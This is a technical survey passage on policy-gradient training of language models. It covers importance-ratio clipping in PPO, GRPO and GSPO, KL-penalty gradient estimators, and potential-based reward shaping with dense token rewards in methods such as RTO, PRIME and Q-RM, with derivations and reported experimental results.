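Generating long responses is slow, so developers often generate a large batch and split it into several mini-batches, with an update after each. From the second update on, the responses come from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by how much more probable it has become:

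$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_t w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

PPO and GRPO never form this product. They apply each $w_t$ to its own token, in the objective

$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

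Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01. Every token is far inside the limits, but the whole response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as probable as it was under the old model. The token-level rule therefore does not limit how much the probability of a long response can change in total. The exact weight would be correct on average but useless in practice, since one response with a weight of 21,000 would dominate the batch.

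Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, therefore proposed a ratio for the whole response, normalised by its length:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Their algorithm, GSPO, clips $s$ instead of each $w_t$, so it keeps or drops a response as a unit. They allow $s$ to range only from 0.9997 to 1.0004, which for 1,000 tokens corresponds to a total ratio between about 0.74 and 1.49. In the example, $s$ is 1.01, far above the limit, so GSPO drops the response if its reward is above average.

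| Algorithm | Baseline or value | Importance ratio | What clipping drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | past rewards, or other responses to the prompt | none | nothing |
| PPO | learned value of each prefix | one per token | single tokens |
| GRPO | average reward of the group | one per token | single tokens |
| GSPO | average reward of the group | one per response | whole responses |

Zheng, Liu and colleagues call GRPO's objective "ill-posed". They argue that GRPO weights each token by a ratio from a single sample at that prefix, which cannot correct a distribution and so only adds noise. They hold that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward.

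This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an importance weight from one sample is noisy but still correct on average, and GSPO also has only one sample for each response it weights. GSPO's ratio $s$ is also not the correct weight for a response, which is the full product of the token ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) classes the token ratio as biased with low variance, the full product as unbiased with high variance, and GSPO's ratio as biased. In the example, the correct weight is 21,000, but GRPO and GSPO both multiply the gradient by 1.01 before clipping, so they differ only in what clipping drops.

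### Token ratios as an approximation

There is also a positive case for token ratios, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues made five months after GSPO, from the same team at Alibaba. Write each ratio as $w_t = 1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is now a small change in probability. Multiplying out gives

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \text{products of two or more } \delta_t.$$

If the products are negligible, the gradient of the response's ratio equals the gradient of the sum of the token ratios. A token-level objective is then a first-order approximation to the response-level one. The two gradients are identical at the first update, when every $w_t$ is 1.

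The approximation is accurate only when the total change across all tokens is small, so a small change per token is not enough in a long response. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.0001, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With ratios of 1.01, the exact product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

The ratios move away from 1 as the responses age. They also do so because developers use different software for generating text and for training, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested both effects on a 30-billion-parameter model with 4,096 mathematics problems. With a single update per batch, plain REINFORCE with a correction for the software mismatch was the most stable method and scored best. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. With several updates per batch, training also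 collapsed without clipping.

Clipping seemed dispensable in 2024 because, in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, the model hardly changed between generating a response and being trained on it. Clipping therefore affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

### Do response-level ratios train better models?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, splitting each batch into four mini-batches. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and scored higher on competition mathematics and programming, even though it dropped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did. The team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

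GSPO's advantage in stability was clearest for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their sub-networks for each token. After one update, about 10% of the sub-networks active for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios change sharply. GRPO converged only with Routing Replay, which reuses the old model's choice of sub-networks, while GSPO trained stably without it.

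Later experiments suggest that the clipping rule, not the response-level weight, produced these gains. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weight from GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of full GSPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found GSPO far better than DAPO, a relative of GRPO with token-level ratios. But CISPO, which also uses token-level ratios, did slightly better than GSPO late in training. It caps each ratio but never drops a token. The improvement therefore doesn't require matching the unit of optimisation to the unit of reward.

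GSPO was still a common starting point in 2026. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, builds on it, and *ReSPO* (2026) describes it as more stable than GRPO. Its weaknesses are now better known. *ReSPO* argues that the exponent $1/|y|$ makes GSPO treat short and long responses differently. For example, a good response that has become 1.2 times as probable exceeds GSPO's limit if it has 100 tokens but not if it has 1,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that large changes in token probabilities can cancel out. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.5 and the other half have a ratio of 1/1.5, GSPO's ratio is exactly 1 and the response stays within the limit.

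The two levels can also be combined. GSPO-token, a variant of GSPO, keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. It reduces to GSPO when all tokens in a response have the same advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) uses this construction to give some tokens in a response more credit than others.

### Averaging over responses or tokens

The exact gradient sums a term for each token in the response. GRPO divides this sum by the response's length, so each response has the same total weight, and a token in a long response has less weight than one in a short response. For a fixed baseline, the result is the gradient of a different objective, in which the reward minus the baseline is divided by the length.

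If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the baseline is 0.5, dividing by response length gives a correct answer a weight of 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000. Wrong answers of the same lengths get −0.005 and −0.0005. The algorithm therefore favours short correct answers over long ones and long wrong answers over short ones, although the reward doesn't depend on length. CISPO avoids this within a group by dividing by the group's total number of tokens.

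In the experiments of Zheng, Lin and colleagues, dividing by each response's length left training stable but lowered the final scores.

### A KL penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

Because the KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, algorithms estimate it token by token. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, two estimates are common:

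$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The average of $u$ over the model's own tokens is 1, so both have the correct average, and $k_3$ usually varies less. But developers need the gradient, and a correct value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. The model's parameters affect both the estimate $k$ and the samples over which it is averaged:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta].$$

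If a developer adds $k$ to the loss and lets software differentiate it, the software computes only the first term. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the effect for a single choice. With $k_1$, the first term is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. With $k_3$, which GRPO uses in its loss, the result is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

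Reversing the divergence changes the best policy to $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - r(y))$, where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a poor response then falls much more slowly than under the exponential formula. For the four complete responses with $\beta = 1$, the new formula gives AB, the worst response, a probability of 9.3% instead of 5.6%.

Differentiating token by token causes a second error, even if the gradient at each token is correct. A token also determines which prefixes come next, and therefore which penalties apply later. In the same example, the optimal policy incurs a penalty of 0.37 at the second token after an A and none after a B. A loss that adds up separate token penalties leaves this difference out of the first token's gradient, so training would converge to a 64% probability of a first A instead of the optimal 56%.

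PPO's usual formula subtracts $k_1$ from the reward, which avoids both errors when the algorithm counts later rewards in full. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics, with one update per batch.

| Estimate | Placed in | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | correct | stable |
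| $k_1$ | loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| $k_3$ | reward | biased | collapsed |
| $k_3$ | loss | biased | stable |

Of the two stable options, putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. With $\beta = 0.05$, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

The size of the effect depends on how far the model moves from its starting point. Tang and Munos found little difference between using a correct gradient and putting $k_3$ in the loss when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference. When they trained that model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it starts much further from, training with $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. A correct token-level gradient did better, and the full response-level gradient did better still.

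### Why online training can beat offline fitting

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as DPO if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and the policy can also represent the optimum. Unlike the similar result of Shi and colleagues, this doesn't require unlimited comparisons. Generating new responses adds no human judgments, so even with a perfect gradient, reinforcement learning should have no advantage over DPO.

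Their experiments used DPO's loss for both offline and online training, to rule out differences between algorithms. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline version learned from human comparisons of summaries. The online version generated 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst. The online version did better by 10 to 12 percentage points.

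A difference in regularisation can't explain the whole gap, because both versions had the same penalty for diverging from the reference model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to learn the policy directly, and the policy's token probabilities encode $Q^*$, which is often far more complicated than the reward. Consistent with this, reward models that score the complete response predicted held-out preferences better than models that add up token log-probabilities, even when both started from the same network and were trained on the same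 data.

If the explanation is right, the gap should close when writing is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and a model that knows it could copy it. Another pass of offline training still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

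These tests cover one kind of task, and the researchers don't rule out smaller effects from other causes, such as the poor coverage of fixed datasets. If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because these would determine the right probabilities at every prefix. But the gap stayed roughly constant as they increased the data up to the full dataset.

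## Can dense token rewards change the best policy, or only how fast it is learned?

Labelers and answer checkers usually judge finished responses, so in most training the reward arrives with the last token. If a proof goes wrong in its third line, the low score comes hundreds of tokens later, and the algorithm has to identify which tokens caused it. A dense reward gives a reward at every token. Whether this changes the best policy depends on what the token rewards add up to over each response.

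### The equal-totals test

If two token rewards, $r$ and $r'$, have the same total on every complete response to a prompt, the whole-response formula gives the same soft-optimal policy for both. For a fixed $\beta$ and reference model, that policy in turn determines each response's total reward up to an additive constant, $V^*(x)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. Two token rewards therefore share a soft-optimal policy exactly when, for each prompt, their totals differ by the same amount on every response.

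The token-level view leads to the same test. Add up the difference between the two rewards over the tokens written so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{k<t} \big[r'(s_k,a_k) - r(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

A prefix records every token that led to it, so this sum depends only on the prefix. The next token changes the sum by $r' - r$, which gives

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This change to the reward is called potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policy in any MDP. This follows from the soft Bellman equations for text, because shaping lowers the value of each prefix $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ and lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ by the same amount for every token $a$, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

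The four-response example shows the test at work. Each cell gives the reward for the first token plus the reward for the second.

| Token rewards | AA | AB | BA and BB | Probability of a first A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 + 2.197 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1.386 | 0.556 |
| Log ratios of the optimal policy | 0.105 + 0.588 | 0.105 − 1.609 | −0.118 + 0 | 0.556 |
| Bonus of 1 for a first A | 1 + 2.197 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1.386 | 0.773 |
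| The same bonus, taken back at the second token | 1 + 1.197 | 1 − 1 | 0 + 1.386 | 0.556 |

The log ratios of each response add up to its reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.504, so the policy is the same. The bonus raises the totals of AA and AB but not those of BA and BB, so the policy shifts towards A. Subtracting the bonus at the second token restores the original totals and policy.

The bonus that the model keeps also comes from a potential, one that rises to 1 after a first A and stays there. Shaping is harmless only if the potential has the same value after every finished response and the shaping reward uses the algorithm's own discount factor. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general form of this reward as $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. If an algorithm discounts by 0.9 but the designer leaves out $\gamma$, a bonus of 1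 at the first token that is taken back at the second is reduced by only 0.9, so the model keeps 0.1.

*Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the potential must stay fixed while the policy learns, and proposes a value model for response length as the potential. Because the added rewards cancel over a response, this shaping does not reward answers for being short.

The test is stricter than necessary for training without a KL penalty. Doubling every reward in the example leaves AA as the response with the highest reward but raises its soft-optimal probability from 0.500 to 0.711. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey on reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, presents potential-based shaping as the only change that preserves the optimal policy. This is true of shaping rules that must work in every environment, but in a single environment many other changes also leave the best response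 unchanged.

### Rewards that depend on later tokens

The token-level argument assumes that a token's reward is fixed once the language model has written the token. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the reward model's score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each token. They show that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping and conclude that the optimal policy does not change.

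The objective is the same because the tokens' shares add up to the original score. But each share depends on the score of the finished response, and therefore on later tokens. PPO weights each token only by rewards from that token onward, so it leaves out the token's effect on the shares of earlier tokens.

Suppose each token in the four-response example receives half of the response's score. After a first A, the second token affects both halves, but the algorithm counts only the half assigned to the second token. It compares rewards of 1.10 and 0 instead of 2.197 and 0, so it converges to a probability of 0.75 for a second A rather than the optimal policy's 0.9. Postponing a reward never causes this error, because later tokens cannot affect a reward that earlier tokens have already determined.

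### What comparisons reveal about single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues use shaping in *From r to Q* to say which rewards DPO can represent. They call two token rewards equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any reference model and any $\beta$ above zero, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

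as long as the value after the end of a response is zero. The proof uses the optimal policy's log ratio, which equals $r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. This is the original reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. Earlier work had shown that this change preserves the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues add that it also preserves the predicted preferences.

DPO can therefore represent the best policy for any dense reward, but it cannot recover the reward itself, because equivalent rewards predict the same choice in every comparison. Collecting more comparisons of whole responses would not show which token should be rewarded.

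With enough comparisons, DPO finds a definite log ratio for each token. This ratio measures how much the token improves or worsens the response's prospects, assuming the optimal policy finishes it. It depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences. In the four-response example, AA's second token has most of the credit because the reference model writes a second A only half the time. If it wrote a second A after a first one 90% of the time, the log ratios for AA would change from 0.105 and 0.588 to 0.296 and 0.093, and the first token would have most of the credit.

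A negative log ratio does not necessarily mark a mistake. At any prefix, the average over the reference model's own tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to explain why the implicit rewards of preferred responses fall during DPO training. Developers often make the reference model by training it on those same responses, so any move away from the reference model lowers their average log ratio.

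### Do trained models find the wrong words?

To see whether DPO assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues put two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. They changed the applicant's offer from 38,000 dollars to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. They then coloured each token by its log ratio under a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error stood out even though the text before it already contained the first.

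The result is compatible with the limit on what can be learned from comparisons. A false salary spoils the summary whatever follows, so the salary's log ratio should be low even if labelers judge the summary only at the end. But the evidence is qualitative, and the researchers call for larger studies.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrary example, which colours two answers to a school mathematics problem in the same way. The DPO model gave high rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, and it overlooked the amounts of money the solution depended on. A few coloured texts cannot show how often either result occurs.

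Rafailov and colleagues got a gain of 10 to 15% from beam search. This is less direct evidence, but it suggests that a DPO model's probabilities contain useful information about unfinished text. They measured the gain on 256 held-out prompts with models trained at three values of $\beta$, and it was comparable to published gains from searching with a separate value network. However, they tested only DPO models with different numbers of beams, so the experiment does not separate the effect of preference training from the general effect of beam search.

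### Why the division of a reward affects learning

If the best policy depends only on totals, one might expect the division among tokens to be irrelevant. For an exact policy gradient, it is. With a potential that is zero after the end, shaping changes the weight of token $t$ to

$$\sum_{k \ge t} r'(s_k,a_k) = \sum_{k \ge t} r(s_k,a_k) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The extra term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged.

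*RED* (2024), which derives token rewards from an existing reward model, makes a related argument that shaping leaves each token's advantage unchanged, and therefore also the direction of the policy gradient. The paper adds that shaping makes learning faster. Shaping would make no difference if the algorithm knew the exact advantages, so any speedup must come from its effect on errors and noise in the estimates.

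In PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later contributes directly with a weight of only 0.6%, and the value network has to supply the rest. A dense reward can provide this information earlier. Ideally, it is built from a potential equal to the exact value of each prefix under the current policy. Each token's reward then equals its advantage, and the algorithm doesn't need to use later tokens. A bad potential can slow learning, even though the best policy stays the same.

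### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues designed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) to give PPO such a dense reward. They first train a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with DPO and then use its log ratios as token rewards:

$$r_{\text{RTO}}(s_t,a_t) = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

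The last token also receives $\beta_3\, r(x,y)$, a score for the whole response from an ordinary reward model. Zhong and colleagues include this score to prevent extremely long or short responses. The term with $\beta_2$ is the usual KL penalty.

RTO fails the equal-totals test. Apart from the penalty, PPO's total is $r(x,y)$, while RTO's also contains the DPO model's log ratio for the whole response. The best policy for RTO is therefore

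$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2} e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}.$$

With $\beta_3 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, this is $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ itself, so PPO could at best reproduce the model that supplied its rewards. If DPO and the reward model had both learned the true reward exactly, the two terms would add together, and RTO would have the same effect as PPO with a smaller KL penalty. In the four-response example with every coefficient equal to 1, RTO would double the rewards and raise the probability of AA to 0.711.

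In practice, changing the target mattered less than how dense the reward was. Zhong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on the UltraFeedback dataset and compared RTO with PPO and three variants that distribute the rewards differently. The scores are win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Total reward | Where the model receives it | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
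|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | response score | last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | response score plus DPO log ratio | every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | same as RTO | end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | same as RTO | last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | response score | every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, it also beat SimPO, which scored 25.5, and TDPO, a token-level version of DPO, which scored 20.1.

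RTO, Semi-RTO and DDPO have the same best policy, because they give each response the same total reward and differ only in when they give it. Their scores still differ by up to 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. A perfect optimiser would have scored the same with all three, so these gaps show how far PPO falls short of its objective when the reward comes late.

RS-PPO separates the effect of dense rewards from the effect of changing the target. It gives RTO's token rewards but subtracts the DPO model's log ratio for the whole response at the last token, so the rewards add up to the response score alone. It did about as well as RTO, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that RTO succeeds mainly because of reward shaping. The PPO baseline used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO's had 1 billion. This weakens the comparison with PPO, because PPO and RS-PPO have the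 same kind of total but not exactly the same scores.

RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about one eighth of the data and kept improving as the data grew, while PPO levelled off early.

### A theoretical case for token rewards

Zhong and colleagues also argue that token rewards make the best response easier to find. Suppose a vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses have length $H$, and a strong model $\pi^*$ scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$. A learner given only this score may have to try all $A^H$ responses.

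A learner that sees the log-probability of each token can rule out many responses at once, because a text's probability never rises as it grows longer. If some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can discard every continuation of any prefix whose probability is below that level. It then needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$ tries. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length 10 and a best response of probability one quarter, it needs at most 8 tries instead of 1,024.

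The saving comes from how the reward is divided among tokens. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so the learner can rule out every continuation once the running total is low. A token reward that gave the same total only at the last token would have the same best policy, but it wouldn't let the learner rule out any continuations early. The learner in this argument also receives exact token scores from the judge, whereas RTO has to estimate its token rewards from comparisons of whole responses, which contain no separate judgment of each token.

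A second theorem covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons, where a token's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learning method lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce. If the data cover the features of the optimal policy's tokens, the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

That condition is hard to meet if the features can express reward shaping, because some combinations of features then cancel in every comparison, and no amount of data covers them. The bound stays large, even though these combinations don't affect the best policy.

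### Implicit process rewards

Problems with checkable answers give a different kind of label, right or wrong. Training a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, normally requires people or many extra samples to label those steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* by writing the reward of a whole response as a log ratio, $r_\phi(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. They train $\pi_\phi$ on outcomes alone, then use the log ratio of each token as its reward. Further training on step-level labels brought no improvement in their experiments, which used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each.

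*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these token rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, samples several responses to each problem, checks the answers, updates $\pi_\phi$ to predict which are correct, and trains the policy on the checker's reward plus the token log ratios. Updating $\pi_\phi$ continually matters because a fixed $\pi_\phi$ gradually became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the policy changed. Starting $\pi_\phi$ as a copy of the initial policy, which gives every token a reward of zero at first, worked better than training it beforehand on 500,000 additional responses.

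Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME with the RLOO baseline averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for RLOO with the checker's reward alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps RLOO needed.

PRIME also fails the equal-totals test, because it adds $r_\phi(y)$ to the checker's reward. One of the experiments shows that this change of total was important. Let $v_\phi(s)$ be the sum of the log ratios up to a prefix, multiplied by $\beta$, and let $r_o(y)$ be the checker's reward. Cui and colleagues compared four weights for token $t$, without discounting:

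| Weight for token $t$ | Total reward | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| $r_o(y)$ | $r_o(y)$ | 36.0 |
| $r_o(y) - V(s_t)$, with a learned value network | $r_o(y)$ | 35.8 |
| $r_o(y) - v_\phi(s_t)$ | $r_o(y)$ | 36.6 |
| $r_o(y) + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(s_t)$ | $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$ | 37.8 |

The third row uses the log ratios only as a baseline, so its target is the same as in the first two. The fourth row uses the same baseline and adds $v_\phi(y)$, which equals $r_\phi(y)$. This addition raised the test score by 1.2 points, and the fourth version clearly outperformed the others in training. In RTO's ablation, by contrast, restoring the original total barely reduced performance. One plausible reason is that the checker only marks mathematics answers right or wrong, while $r_\phi$ grades responses more finely.

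PRIME sets the KL penalty to zero, so under the checker's reward alone, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. The implicit reward adds a preference among correct answers, and it can also favour answers by length. To reduce noise, PRIME subtracts the average token reward of the other responses from the reward at every token, which changes a response's total reward by an amount that depends on its length. If the average is −0.001, subtracting it adds 0.1 to a response of 100 tokens and 1 to a response of 1,000 tokens, which is as much as the reward for a correct answer. Subtracting a baseline only once per response would avoid this length effect.

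In DPO, the value of the prompt cancels between the two responses, but a right-or-wrong label applies to only one response, so the value does not cancel. Because the probabilities of all correct responses add up to at most 1, a reference model that answers correctly with probability $p$ gives its correct answers an average implicit reward of at most $\beta \log(1/p)$. With $p = 0.5$ and PRIME's $\beta$ of 0.05, the limit is 0.035, which corresponds to a 51% predicted chance of being correct. The implicit reward can still rank answers to the same problem, but its size is not a reliable measure of correctness.

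*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to the steps of an agent. It uses the policy from before the latest update as the reference model and compares trajectories that start from the same task.

### Q-RM and the missing normalisation

Chen and colleagues consider log ratios unreliable as token rewards because they come from a model that also has to generate text. Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that gives each token a score $Z(s,a)$. It learns from comparisons of whole responses through their average token scores:

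$$P(y^w \succ y^l) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{1}{|y^w|}\sum_t Z(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \frac{1}{|y^l|}\sum_t Z(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big] - m\Big),$$

with $\beta = 0.2$ and a constant $m = 2$. During reinforcement learning, $Z$ takes the place of $Q^*$. The algorithm weights each token by its own score, in PPO after subtracting a learned baseline, and doesn't add up the scores of later tokens.

This use of $Z$ requires the scores to compare the possible tokens at each prefix correctly, as well as to have correct totals. The derivation starts from normalised log-probabilities, which would ensure correct comparisons, but normalising means summing over the whole vocabulary at each step. Chen and colleagues avoid the sum by assuming that the optimal policy is almost deterministic, so that the largest score at each prefix dominates. They then replace these largest scores, together with a term for the difference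 in length, with the constant $m$.

This step removes the link between $Z$ and $Q^*$. The training loss depends only on each response's average, so shaping $Z$ doesn't change any prediction. In the four-response example, putting all the reward on the last token fits every comparison, and so does adding a bonus for a first A and subtracting it at the second token. Used as estimates of $Q^*$ with $\beta = 1$, the end-only scores give a first A a probability of 0.5 and the scores with the bonus give it 0.73, while the correct probability is 0.556. Whether Q-RM learns scores close to $Q^*$ therefore depends on how the network generalises. DPO avoids this ambiguity because a language model's token probabilities must sum to 1 at every prefix.

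It worked well in experiments by Chen and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from a 70-billion-parameter one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward model | With PPO | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| DPO log ratios | 48.0 | 47.6 |
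| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The whole-response model and the DPO model were better than Q-RM at picking the preferred response from a pair, but they produced worse policies. This fits the equal-totals test, because accuracy on whole responses measures only the totals, not how they are divided among tokens.

Chen and colleagues also report that PPO needed about one twelfth as many samples to reach the same accuracy on GSM8K with Q-RM as with the whole-response reward. But this comparison favors Q-RM, because they ran PPO with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward 100 tokens away to 0.003% of its size. That weakens a reward at the end of the response far more than token scores, which take effect immediately. The gain of 4.7 points with REINFORCE is better evidence that the token scores themselves help.

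### Values and advantages as rewards

Another common way to get token or step rewards is to let some policy $\mu$ finish the response many times from each point and record how often it succeeds. This estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the average reward if $\mu$ takes over after token $a$ is added to the prefix $s$. Subtracting the prefix's value, $V^\mu(s)$, gives the advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policy for any $\mu$, while using $Q^\mu$ can change it.

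For text, both results follow from adding up the rewards. Because the current prefix and token determine the next prefix, $A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$. Using $A^\mu$ as the reward is therefore shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, and it changes the total only by $V^\mu(x)$. $Q^\mu$ lacks the $-V^\mu(s_t)$ term, so the values of the intermediate prefixes accumulate in the total.

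If $\mu$ is the reference model in the four-response example, its average reward is 1.10 after a first A and 1.39 after a first B, so $Q^\mu$ adds 1.10 to the totals of AA and AB and 1.39 to those of BA and BB. The probability of a first A falls from 0.556 to 0.484, making B the more likely first token. In the problem that Jia and colleagues construct, where total rewards lie between 0 and 1, optimising $Q^\mu$ loses at least a third of a point of total reward.

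The error can be much larger in long responses. If $\mu$ succeeds 60% of the time from most prefixes, the reward is about 0.6 per token, or about 60 for a 100-token response. A wrong final answer reduces the total by at most 1, so the model gets more reward from writing a longer response than from answering correctly.

Summing imperfect scores adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a method, PURE, that counters this by using the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps contribute nothing, so a single step with an undeservedly high score can't compensate for a bad one. PURE deliberately changes the total, so it also changes the best policy for a given set of step rewards.

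*Scaling of Search and Learning* warns that a value function from one policy may be unsuitable for training another, and it cites a 2024 study in which such shaping did harm. This is compatible with the theorem about advantages, because a potential taken from a weak policy doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can be a poor estimate of the current policy's expected return and so slow learning.

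### Is feedback on each step easier to learn from?

The dense rewards discussed so far came from judgments of finished responses. Process supervision instead collects true rewards for individual steps, which takes considerable human labor. Jia and colleagues ask whether a learner with a fixed dataset needs fewer examples with these step rewards than with outcomes alone.

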